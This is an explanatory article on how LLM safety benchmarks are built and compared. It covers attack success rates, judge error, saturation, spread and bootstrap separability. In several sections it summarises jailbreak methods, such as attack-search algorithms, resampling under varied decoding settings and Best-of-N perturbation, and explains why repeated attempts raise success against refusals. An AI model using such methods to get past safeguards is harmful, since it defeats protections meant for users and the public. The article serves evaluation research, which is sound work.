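# Metrics for comparing the discrimination and coverage of LLM safety benchmarks

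## What a safety benchmark is and why benchmarks are compared

A safety benchmark is a set of prompts, with a rule for scoring the answers, that tests whether a language model behaves harmfully. AI companies run these benchmarks before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a document that describes the model and its tests. Academic researchers run them to compare models from different companies or to check whether a new defence works. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists toxic language, bias, untruthfulness and weakness under deliberate attack among the things a safety evaluation may look for. Many benchmarks test only whether a model will help with a request it should refuse.

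Anyone who builds a new safety benchmark has to explain why it is worth having. The explanation often consists of a few statistics, such as how often models fail the benchmark, how much their scores differ, and how varied its prompts are. These statistics are easy to compute, but it is much less clear what they prove about a benchmark. To see why, one has to know what goes into a score.

### From a request to a score

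*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary et al., 2025) defines a safety benchmark as a list of pairs, each containing a seed goal, which is a plain harmful request, and a test prompt made from that goal. The prompt may repeat the goal word for word, or it may be a jailbreak, a rewording meant to get past the model's refusals. A judge (a person, a rule or another model) then evaluates the model's response against the goal and gives a 1 if the model produced the harmful output and a 0 if it did not.

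*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 "behaviours" (its word for seed goals), and 100 of these ask a model to reproduce copyrighted material such as books or song lyrics. For example, a goal might be to write out the full lyrics of a certain song. In the simplest version of the test, the prompt is just that request. The model writes up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), always choosing the most likely next token, so that the same prompt should get the same answer each time. The judge for this item is a rule. *HarmBench* cuts the original text into overlapping chunks and computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the words. It does the same to the model's answer and looks for matches, with some tolerance for small differences. The item scores 1 if the answer contains enough of the song, and 0 if the model refuses or writes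 a new song in the same style.

The attack success rate (ASR) of a model $M$ on a benchmark $B$ is the mean of these verdicts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(M;B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(g,p)\in B}J(g,M(p))$$

where $g$ is a goal, $p$ the prompt made from it, $M(p)$ the model's response, $J$ the judge's verdict and $|B|$ the number of prompts. A model that gives way on 3 prompts out of 100 has an ASR of 3%. Companies often print the complement, so a "harmless response rate" of 97% is the same result. One can also count goals instead of prompts, and call a goal a success for the attacker if any of its prompts works. The two figures may differ a good deal when each goal has several prompts.

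The zeros in the lyrics example may not indicate safety, because a small model that never memorised the song scores 0, just like a model that refuses to reproduce it. Mazeika and colleagues found higher ASRs on the copyright items among the largest models, and they guess that the smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text. For the other harms, they count any clear attempt, so malicious code with bugs still scores 1. A low score on those items should therefore reflect unwillingness rather than inability.

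Judges also make mistakes. For everything except copyright, HarmBench uses a language model fine-tuned for the job, which agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. An older method, which mostly looks for signs of refusal in the text, agreed with them only about 70% of the time. With judges of that older kind, changing how many tokens the model may write could move an ASR by up to 30%. Two ASRs can therefore be compared only if the same judge and settings produced them, whether the comparison is between models or between benchmarks.

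Another part is the model panel, which is easy to overlook because it is not in the dataset. ASR is always measured for particular models on a benchmark, so a builder's claim that "models fail this benchmark 60% of the time" applies only to the models on the builder's panel. The rate might be very different for next year's models.

### Four ways of building one

People can write the prompts themselves or collect existing ones. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 condense the acceptable use policies of four AI companies into one summary. Several of them used this summary as a guide to write requests that would break laws or widely held norms. They then removed or altered requests that many people might make for innocent reasons (their example is writing encryption functions, which both security developers and criminals need). ToxicChat, one of the datasets in the survey by Liu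 and colleagues, instead consists of queries that real users sent to open-source chatbots. Human work of this kind gives close control over the content of each item, but it is slow to repeat for every new generation of models.

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) have a language model write new harmful requests based on documented cases from a public database of AI incidents. Automatic checks remove candidates that are off topic, badly made or wrongly labelled. A small "steering panel" of models answers the remaining candidates, and the results guide the next round of writing towards requests on which models differ. Machine-written requests may not really be harmful. Deniz and colleagues had two people check 200 of the safety items, and both agreed with the label on 93.5% of them.

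An attack algorithm can produce a benchmark's prompts by taking a seed goal and searching automatically for a wording that a target model will not refuse. If a tester runs the algorithm afresh against every model, each model faces different prompts, and Zhang and colleagues point out that small changes in the set-up can then shift the success rate a lot. To avoid this, a tester can run the attack once, on a few models, and then use the same prompts for every model. Zhang and colleagues did this with TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), using HarmBench's goals and four small open models, and treated 500 of the resulting prompts as a benchmark.

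Finally, a builder can select prompts from a large pool. Zhang and colleagues propose this method, which they call JBDistill. They run several attack algorithms to fill the pool, try every prompt on the same four models, and keep mostly the prompts that succeed against many of them. They hope these prompts will also succeed against models that weren't used in the selection.

The four models in that procedure are development models, meaning they were used to build the benchmark. A prompt selected because it worked against a model tends to work against that model again, so ASRs on development models overstate the benchmark's effectiveness. ASRs on held-out models, which were not used to build the benchmark, are more informative. Zhang and colleagues report their results on held-out models, and Deniz and colleagues use three separate panels of models: one to guide the writing, one to select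 the final items and one to produce the published rankings.

In practice, benchmarks mix these methods. SSP-Bench also selects its final items from a pool, and the TAP and JBDistill prompts both start from goals that people wrote for HarmBench. A "hand-written" benchmark and an "attack-derived" one may therefore cover identical harms and differ only in wording.

### Saturation

Benchmark quality became a subject of study largely because strong models stopped failing the old benchmarks. OpenAI's recent models had scored almost perfectly on the company's standard test of requests for forbidden content, and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes that test as "relatively saturated" and no longer useful for measuring incremental change. Deniz and colleagues found the same saturation in public collections of safety tests, where the average safety score had reached 99% or more in one and 97.5%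 in another.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the loss of reliable power to tell the top-performing models apart. Formally, the best models must have statistically similar scores, and those scores must be approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models have similar scores well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation, because better models may still get clearly different scores. It acknowledges that saturation and stagnation are often hard to distinguish, because nobody knows exactly what the highest achievable score is.

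To put a number on saturation they take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$, and divide the gap by its standard error, the amount by which it might vary through chance alone:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

The index $S$ is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and near 0 when the gap is large. By this measure, 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks studied, most of them not about safety, are highly or very highly saturated.

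Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of test items, rather than the true number $n$, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the analysis. Suppose that the best model gives safe answers to 99% of 400 prompts and the fifth-best to 97%. With the square root, 20, the standard error is about 4.4 points, the index is 0.81, and the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 400 prompts, the standard error is about 1 point, the index falls to 0.02, and the two models are just distinguishable at the usual 95% level. In their own sensitivity check on real data, switching to the true $n$ leaves the ordering of the 60 benchmarks much as it was (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them keep the same label. It seems safer to use the index to compare benchmarks with one another than to decide whether any one of them is saturated.

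High scores alone do not make a benchmark saturated. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reports harmless response rates of 98.76% for that model and 97.27% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4. The error margins (0.29 and 0.43 points) do not overlap, and the corresponding ASRs are 1.24% and 2.73%, so the newer model failed less than half as often. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap* that saturation depends on which models are compared and under what protocol, so no fixed score can serve as the threshold. Many benchmark papers give readers no way to check whether a difference between scores is larger than the measurement error. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

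Akhtar and colleagues note that if a benchmark was a sound test to begin with, saturation means that models have learned to do the task. But the same scores can have worse explanations. Public prompts can end up in training data, and a model may refuse a request in its familiar wording but answer it when it is reworded.

OpenAI responded by building a harder test from conversations that resemble real use. In a later system card, OpenAI explains that it built this test around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Choosing such cases lets the test distinguish between models again, but it also means that the failure rate depends partly on how OpenAI chose them. Anyone who builds a benchmark can raise its failure rate in the same way.

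### What makes one benchmark better than another

So researchers have begun to grade the benchmarks themselves. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), for instance, rates language-model benchmarks in general on how well they discriminate between models, how far they are from saturation and how widely developers have adopted them. Comparisons of safety benchmarks rely mainly on three kinds of statistic. Average ASR, which Zhang and colleagues call effectiveness, is the mean ASR across all the models on the panel. Spread is how far apart the models' scores are. Diversity is how much the prompts differ in wording or meaning.

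A benchmark could do well on all of these and still measure the wrong thing. The property a test should measure is its construct, which here might be a model's willingness to help with harm. The lyrics item missed it by scoring ignorance as caution. Deniz and colleagues found another problem in aiXamine, an existing collection of tests whose safety score averages nine of them. Seven check whether the model refuses harmful requests, and two check whether its output contains harmful language. A model that refuses readily does well on the seven but loses marks on the other two, because it gives their classifiers little text to score. The average therefore combines two properties that conflict. A model can also get an ASR of zero by refusing everything, including harmless questions. Deniz and colleagues therefore require validity (whether the items measure the intended construct) as well as discrimination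 and stable rankings, and they insist that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. Zhang and colleagues ask for effectiveness, separability (how reliably the scores differ) and diversity, but they don't list validity separately.

An invented example illustrates the conflict between these standards. Four models, A to D, are tested on two benchmarks, X and Y. Each benchmark has 100 prompts based on the same list of 100 seed goals, and the same judge scores the responses. X has one prompt for each goal, while Y has five prompts for each of 20 goals and none for the other 80.

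| Benchmark | Goals used | Prompts per goal | ASR of A | ASR of B | ASR of C | ASR of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 1 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| Y | 20 | 5 | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% |

Both benchmarks rank the four models in the same order. On Y, even the safest model fails most of the prompts, whereas the results on X might suggest that three of the four are fairly safe. D's score on X is far from the others, and X includes prompts for every goal on the list. If a company has the budget to run only one of the two on a fifth model, which benchmark is better?

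## Average attack success rate: what it measures and how it misleads

The average ASR of a benchmark $B$ is the mean of its ASRs over a panel of $k$ models:

$$\overline{\mathrm{ASR}}(B)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{ASR}(M_j;B)$$

In the invented example, the average attack success rate is (5 + 10 + 15 + 50)/4 = 20% for benchmark X and 81.25% for Y. The builder of Y could truthfully write that models fail Y about four times as often as X.

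There is a good reason to want a high number. If every model on the panel refuses every prompt, the tester has learned nothing about where those models are weak. Each success, on the other hand, is a piece of harmful output that a developer can read and try to prevent, and a benchmark with a high average ASR yields more of them for the same money. It also has more room before it saturates. (An average close to 100% is no use for ranking models, though, because then they all fail together.)

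Average attack success rate is informative, but a higher average does not show that one benchmark is better than another.

### What an ASR estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when two ASRs can be compared. They start with a medical analogy in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. To conclude that the new treatment is better is to make a claim about future patients, whose survival rates the two percentages only estimate. If the 65% was measured after two years and the 40% after three, the figures would not support that conclusion, however many patients took part.

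An ASR is also an estimate. The quantity behind it is a probability,

$$\alpha=\Pr_{g\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s(g,M(p))=1\big]$$

where the goal $g$ is now drawn from some population of goals $\mathcal{D}$, and $s$ is the true criterion for success, such as an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks a policy. The judge $J$ is only a stand-in for $s$. The probability also depends on the conditions of the test, including the model's settings and the number of tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues say that two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (the paper calls this conceptual coherence), and each ASR must be a valid measurement of its own probability.

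Their paper is about comparing models and comparing attacks. Comparing benchmarks looks harder, because two benchmarks usually have different goals by design. The paper does discuss a similar case, in which a researcher finds a higher ASR for one category of harm than for another and concludes that the model is more vulnerable there. But nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts across categories, so the prompts in one may be much harder than those in the other. If the prompts in both categories were a fair sample of what users really ask, the comparison would make sense, and a higher ASR would mean that the model misbehaves more often in that category in actual use. Few safety benchmarks are samples of that kind, so we can't interpret the difference between 20% on X and 81.25% on Y this way.

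Average ASR also depends on the panel. A builder can raise the average by changing any of these factors without improving the benchmark, and can easily do so by accident.

### A weaker panel

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) ran 400 of HarmBench's goals on six models. With one version of the judge's instructions, the attack success rates were 0.5% for MiniMax M2, 5.2% for GPT-4.1, 17.5% for Kimi K2.5, 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23.0% for GLM-5 and 37.5% for DeepSeek V3. The average is 17.6%, but with the same prompts and judge, it would have been 11% for only the four safest models and 25% for only the four least safe.

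In the invented example, D accounts for 50 of the 80 points that go into X's average. Without D, the average falls from 20% to 10%. The average would also be 20% if each of the four models failed a fifth of the prompts, but that would be a different finding.

Comparing two published averages from different panels of models therefore reveals little about the two benchmarks. The comparison is fair in this respect if the builder runs both benchmarks on the same panel. Reporting every model's ASR also helps, because readers can then compute the average for the models they care about.

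### Counting the best of many attempts

A model that refuses a request once may answer it on a second try, because in normal use there is some randomness in how it picks its words. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 1% and 392 tries, this comes to 98%.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model selects words. For each request, they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings. They then used a scoring model to pick the most harmful-looking of the 392 responses, and counted the attack as successful if their judge classified that response as harmful. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, this attack had an ASR of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, a rival attack that adds an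 optimised string of characters to the request. But Huang and colleagues drew only one response per request for GCG, after 500 steps of optimisation. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival with three-year survival.

They also tested how much of the 89% came from the settings and how much from the repetition. Using the same 100 requests and the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, they drew 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. For the 13B model, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time at every setting except the highest temperatures (higher temperatures make word choice more random). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily as the settings became more random.

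Two sets of requests can have the same ASR with one try per request and very different ASRs with many. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The ASR is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If instead every request has a 20% chance of success on each try, one try still gives an ASR of about 20%, but 49 tries give nearly 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a shift in this direction at higher temperatures. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of them moved from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is enough to produce a success over many tries.

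In a further test, they sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of 160 plain requests that Chu and colleagues had published. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR of 31% for the same model and requests with one response each. The best of 17 jailbreak methods, which had about 50 tries, reached 88%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that even the best of these jailbreaks may do little better than sending the plain request 50 times.

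Testers who run a fixed benchmark often take only one response per prompt, but the same effect occurs when a goal has several prompts and the tester counts the goal as a success if any of them works. Y has five prompts for each of its 20 goals, and model A fails 70 of the 100 prompts. Those 70 might be all five prompts for 14 goals, or they might be spread over all 20 goals, so A's ASR on Y could be anything from 70% to 100% when counted by goal. If each prompt for a goal has a 20% chance of success, the goal succeeds 20% of the time with one prompt and 67% of the time with five, assuming the prompts succeed independently.

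Scoring the best of many attempts is reasonable when the concern is a persistent attacker, who can try many times. But the resulting success rate can't be compared with one based on a single attempt.

### Prompts that ask for nothing harmful

If a benchmark includes a harmless request and the judge counts any answer as a failure, even a well-behaved model will fail, because it has no reason to refuse, and the average attack success rate will go up.

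The 160 requests used by Chu and colleagues illustrate the problem. There are ten for each of 16 categories, taken from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Without any jailbreak, the ASRs ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and reached 80% to 94% in certain categories, such as adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to check whether the models were really that unsafe. One adult-content request asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A straightforward answer to either would not clearly break any of the five companies' policies.

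They then compared each of the ten items on political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force when Chu and colleagues did their study. Complying would clearly break the policy for only one item, which asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly not violations. Many of the items begin with "Can you" and ask whether the model can do something without giving enough detail to do it. One asks for "campaign materials" for various demographic groups but never mentions politics, and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request.

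Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. A model that also refused it but answered the other nine items would have an ASR of 90% in this category, if the judge counted every answer as a success. Chu and colleagues reported an ASR above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on political activities, and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues think this conclusion is misleading. Some of their borderline verdicts are debatable, since the policy forbids helping with political campaigning as well as doing it, and they go through the items in only one of the 16 categories. But a category in which only one item in ten is a clear violation can't support a claim about how often models break the rule.

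Developers sometimes disagree about what counts as harm. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. A developer might allow these questions, and its model would then score worse for behaving as intended. The paper recommends that benchmarks include only content that most or all developers consider harmful.

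The effect on an average can be large. Suppose someone replaces 20 typical prompts in X with harmless questions that all four models answer, and the judge marks every answer as harmful. The average ASR rises from 20% to 36%, although the new questions expose no new weakness. The danger is probably greatest for a builder who searches automatically for prompts that most models answer, because most models answer harmless questions.

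### A lenient judge

The last factor that affects an ASR is the judge. A judge can be lenient towards the attacker, often calling a response harmful when a careful person would not. A simple formula gives the effect of this leniency on the ASR.

Let $a$ be the true rate, the share of prompts on which the model really produces harmful output. The judge flags some share of the harmful responses, called the true positive rate (TPR), and these contribute TPR × $a$ to the ASR. It also wrongly flags some share of the harmless responses, the false positive rate (FPR). Harmless responses make up $1-a$ of the total, so

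$$\text{expected ASR}=\mathrm{TPR}\times a+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge's errors can make two models with the same true ASR appear different. Both models give harmful responses to half the prompts ($a=0.5$), and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the measured ASR is expected to be 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This would happen if the judge flagged 76% of the first model's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones (0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46), but 90% and 30% for the second model (0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60). A builder who reports only that the judge is "80% accurate" has therefore not ruled out a false difference between models.

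Something similar seems to have happened with published results. Guan and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart that the automatic judge's verdicts gave ASRs of about 12.5% for o1 and 21% for Claude. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance ($p\approx 0.004$). But Guan and colleagues also had people label the responses, and those labels gave ASRs of 8% and 10%, a difference that could easily arise by chance ($p\approx 0.38$). The judge had overstated the ASR of both models, by about 4.5 points for o1 and 11 for Claude.

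In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open judge models on 100 responses, half of which human annotators had labelled harmful. The table gives the judges' measured error rates and the ASR that the formula predicts from those rates for two values of $a$.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR if $a$ = 50% | Expected ASR if $a$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 0.88 | 0.22 | 55% | 25% |
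| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.10 | 30% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 54% | 16% |
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.12 | 55% | 16% |

When half the responses are harmful, ShieldGemma's figure is far too low because it misses half of the harmful ones. The last column is more worrying for anyone testing strong models, because a model that really fails 5% of the time would get an ASR between 12% and 25%, mostly from the judge's mistakes. These figures are rough because each error rate comes from only 50 responses. The false positive rates may also overstate those in ordinary use, because most harmless responses to a safety benchmark are plain refusals, which judges rarely get wrong.

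The rates also change with the style of the response. When Eiras and colleagues had another model rewrite the same responses as stories, human labels did not change, but the share of harmful responses that HarmBench's judge missed rose from 12% to 36%. The ASR it measures on that set would fall from 55% to 39%, so a model that tends to answer with stories would look safer than it is.

Other checks have found judges whose errors mostly inflate the ASR. In *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that take audio input, annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses and missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe ones, so it reported 45% of the sample as unsafe when the true share was 37%. *SARSteer* concludes that its ASRs are upper limits and that the defence works, if anything, better than reported. The first conclusion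 is plausible, but the second also requires the judge to make the same mistakes with the defence as without it, and the pooled counts can't show whether it does.

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reach a much harsher verdict. They ran five attacks on four open models, collected responses that one judge had flagged as harmful, and obtained human labels for 6,642 of them. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges often did little better than guessing. HarmBench's judge correctly classified about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests. The title somewhat overstates the problem, because the study labelled only responses that a judge had already flagged. This excluded the easy refusals, so the figures describe performance on hard cases rather than the error rate over a whole benchmark.

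Their design is well suited to a different question, namely how many of the reported successes are real. They multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of flagged responses that humans also called harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, an attack that resamples a request with small random changes up to 10,000 times, from the highest ASR to the lowest. Beyer and colleagues explain that this kind of attack gains so much because every extra response gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and these mistakes are independent, a model that never does anything harmful would still get an ASR of about 40% with 50 tries per goal.

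Even with a single judge, ASR depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. Xinran Zhang wrote twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses with each. DeepSeek V3's ASR ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. The average over the six models ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, so rewording the instructions could triple it. Most of the variation was in the copyright items, where it is often debatable whether a paraphrase counts as a violation. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. The study had no human labels, so we can't tell which version was right.

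Writing a better definition of success into the judge's instructions is also not enough. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the stated definition of safety conflicted with their existing standard of safety. The judge may therefore apply a different criterion from the one the benchmark's builder publishes.

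### When average ASR is still informative

An inaccurate judge can still rank models correctly. If its TPR and FPR are the same for every model, the expected ASR is a linear function of the true rate, so the models stay in the right order as long as TPR is larger than FPR, though the gaps between them shrink. In Xinran Zhang's study, DeepSeek V3 had the highest ASR under all twelve versions of the instructions. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were much closer to each other, and in 84% of the random resamplings of the goals, at least two versions disagreed about which of the two was safer. Large differences in ASR are therefore more believable than small ones, provided that the judge isn't especially error-prone on one model's style of answer.

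With some human labels one can also correct the figure. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

In the example with the two equally unsafe models, this correction turns both 46% and 60% back into 50%. It needs separate error rates for each model and each attack, so Chouldechova and colleagues want builders to report them separately. Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new attack or defence should check about 100 responses by hand. That is enough to detect a very inaccurate judge, but too few for a precise correction. If 50 of the 100 responses are harmless and the judge flags ten of those 50, the FPR could plausibly be from about 9% to 31%.

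A high average is also informative if the benchmark's builder claims only that the failures exist. Whatever the rate, one successful attack proves that a model can fail in that way, provided someone has read the response and confirmed the failure. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of attacks, as a source of examples, from their criticism.

Average attack success rates are easiest to compare when both benchmarks start from the same goals and use the same panel, judge and number of tries. If people have checked the goals and the judge, a higher average then means that the wording of the prompts is better at getting past refusals. It does not by itself show that the benchmark is better.

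X and Y come fairly close to this. They share a panel and a judge, and Y's 20 goals are all in X. The builder could compute X's average on just those 20 goals and compare it with Y's. Without that data, we can still work out the highest that average could be. A fails only 5 prompts on X, so it fails at most 5 of these 20, or 25%. The maximum is 50% for B, 75% for C and 100% for D, so X's average on Y's goals is at most 62.5%. At least 19 of the 61 points between the two benchmarks therefore can't come from Y's choice of goals. If the judge is equally reliable on both, those points reflect more effective prompts. The other 42 might come entirely from Y's choice of easier goals.

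## Spread and separability: what they measure and how they mislead

Average ASR doesn't show how far apart the models' scores are. The scores help a tester choose between models only if they differ by more than chance would explain. Measures of spread describe the size of the differences, and separability estimates how many of them are too large to be due to chance.

### Measures of spread

Let $a_j$ be the ASR of model $j$ and $\bar a$ the average over the $k$ models on the panel. The usual measures are the range, the standard deviation (SD) and the mean absolute deviation (MAD):

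$$\text{range}=\max_j a_j-\min_j a_j,\qquad \text{SD}=\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{j}(a_j-\bar a)^2},\qquad \text{MAD}=\frac1k\sum_{j}|a_j-\bar a|$$

The range depends only on the two most extreme models. The SD and the MAD depend on all of them, but the SD gives more weight to distant models because it squares the distances. (Some software divides by $k-1$ instead of $k$, which makes the SD larger, noticeably so on a small panel.)

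*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) uses the MAD to build benchmarks automatically. A language model proposes topics and writes questions about them, and the program looks for topics that maximise a weighted sum of difficulty, novelty and the MAD of the models' accuracies. The paper includes the MAD because two models with very similar scores may swap places after a small change, such as leaving out some of the questions. However, the program uses the MAD only for tests of knowledge and skill. For safety tests, it requires that the requests concern harmful topics and maximises only the average ASR, so the search does not favour prompts on which models differ.

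A builder can also count the pairs of models whose ASRs differ by more than a fixed margin, such as 5 points. This count is easy to understand, but the result can depend on the margin chosen. In the invented example, four of the six pairs are more than 5 points apart on each benchmark. With a margin of 10 points, X has three such pairs and Y has two.

The table gives each statistic with and without model D in the panel. The last row is separability, which the next part explains.

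| Statistic | X | Y | X without D | Y without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range (points) | 45 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| SD (points) | 17.7 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| MAD (points) | 15 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Pairs more than 5 points apart | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Separability | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With all four models, X has more than twice the spread of Y by the first three measures. Without D, Y has more spread than X. Although the MAD, unlike the SD, doesn't square deviations, D still accounts for exactly half of X's MAD. Deviations above and below the average always cancel, so a model alone on its side of the average contributes as much to the MAD as all the others together.

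None of these formulas contains the number of prompts, so with 5,000 prompts a MAD of 5 points might be solid evidence that the models differ, while with 50 it might be mostly noise.

### Separability

Separability takes the number of prompts into account. Safety researchers use the version that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They built Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult questions that a program selected from 200,000 user prompts on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Arena-Hard-Auto tests the quality of a model's answers, not their safety, and they wanted to show that it distinguishes strong models better than older tests do.

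Their method starts with a confidence interval for each model, a range of plausible values for its score. To get the interval, one takes the model's results on the $n$ prompts and draws $n$ of them at random with replacement, so that some results come up several times and others not at all. One computes the score on this new sample and repeats the process many times (100 times, in the Arena-Hard paper). The middle 95% of the scores form the bootstrap interval. Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to safety by using ASR as the score:

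$$\mathrm{Sep}(B)=\frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\big[C_i\cap C_j=\emptyset\big]$$

Here $C_i$ is the interval of model $i$, and $\binom{k}{2}=k(k-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. For an ASR, the interval is close to

$$a\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

unless the benchmark is small or the ASR is very near 0 or 100%.

On X, this gives about 1–9% for A, 4–16% for B, 8–22% for C and 40–60% for D. The intervals of A, B and C all overlap with one another, but D's overlaps with none of them, so three of the six pairs are separated. On Y, the intervals are 61–79%, 72–88%, 78–92% and 84–96%, so only A and D are separated.

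Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of the pairs among 20 leading models, while MT-Bench, a similar but older test, separated 22.6%. Part of this gap comes from size, because the comparison used 500 prompts for Arena-Hard-Auto and 160 for MT-Bench. Confidence intervals shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so MT-Bench's would be about 43% narrower if it had 500 similar prompts. Size can't explain everything, though, because AlpacaEval 2.0 has 800 prompts and separated 83.2% of the pairs, slightly fewer than Arena-Hard-Auto did with 500.

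### One unusual model can separate many pairs

A panel of ten models has 45 pairs. If one model's score is far from the others, its nine pairs are separated even when the other nine models have identical scores. Separability is then 9/45, or 20%, although the benchmark cannot rank those nine models against each other.

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment includes such a model, a version of Llama 3 with an added defence called circuit breakers. On one of their benchmarks its ASR was 7%, while the other nine models all had ASRs above 60%. Its nine pairs therefore account for 20 of the 71 percentage points of separability that they report for that benchmark. Without this model, 23 of the remaining 36 pairs (64%) would be separated.

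A panel made up of two very different groups inflates separability even more. Five very safe models and five very unsafe ones form 45 pairs. In 25 of these (56%), the models come from different groups, and almost any test would separate all 25. A builder who wants to know whether a benchmark can rank strong models should therefore compute separability on strong models only.

With a panel of ten models, each pair accounts for 2.2 percentage points of separability, so two benchmarks that score 84% and 87% may differ by a single pair. One more prompt could easily change whether that pair is separated.

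### The number of prompts and the level of the scores

With 500 prompts, the interval is about ±4.4 points for a model with an ASR of 50%. Two models near that level must be almost 9 points apart before their intervals stop overlapping. At an ASR of 90%, the interval is only about ±2.6 points, so a gap of a little over 5 points is enough to separate them. With 100 prompts, as in X and Y, two models near 50% must be almost 20 points apart.

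A builder can thus raise separability by adding more prompts of the same quality. The added prompts help someone who can run them all, but each prompt isn't necessarily better at distinguishing models. A fair comparison of the prompts themselves uses the same number from each benchmark, which is why Zhang and colleagues drew 500 prompts from the larger benchmarks in their comparison.

### Overlapping intervals can hide a clear difference

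It is tempting to conclude that two models with overlapping intervals are indistinguishable, but non-overlap is a stricter condition than the usual test. Let $\mathrm{SE}_1$ and $\mathrm{SE}_2$ be the standard errors of two ASRs. The intervals fail to overlap only if

$$|a_1-a_2|>1.96\,(\mathrm{SE}_1+\mathrm{SE}_2)$$

whereas a direct test of the difference, treating the two scores as independent, requires only

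$$|a_1-a_2|>1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2}$$

If the standard errors are equal, non-overlap requires a gap about 41% larger than the direct test does. On X, models A and C have ASRs of 5% and 15%. This 10-point difference passes the direct test, which requires 8.2 points, but the models count as "not separated" because their intervals overlap unless the gap is at least 11.3 points. The direct test distinguishes four of the six pairs on X and three of the six on Y. Much of X's advantage in separability therefore comes from the strict non-overlap criterion.

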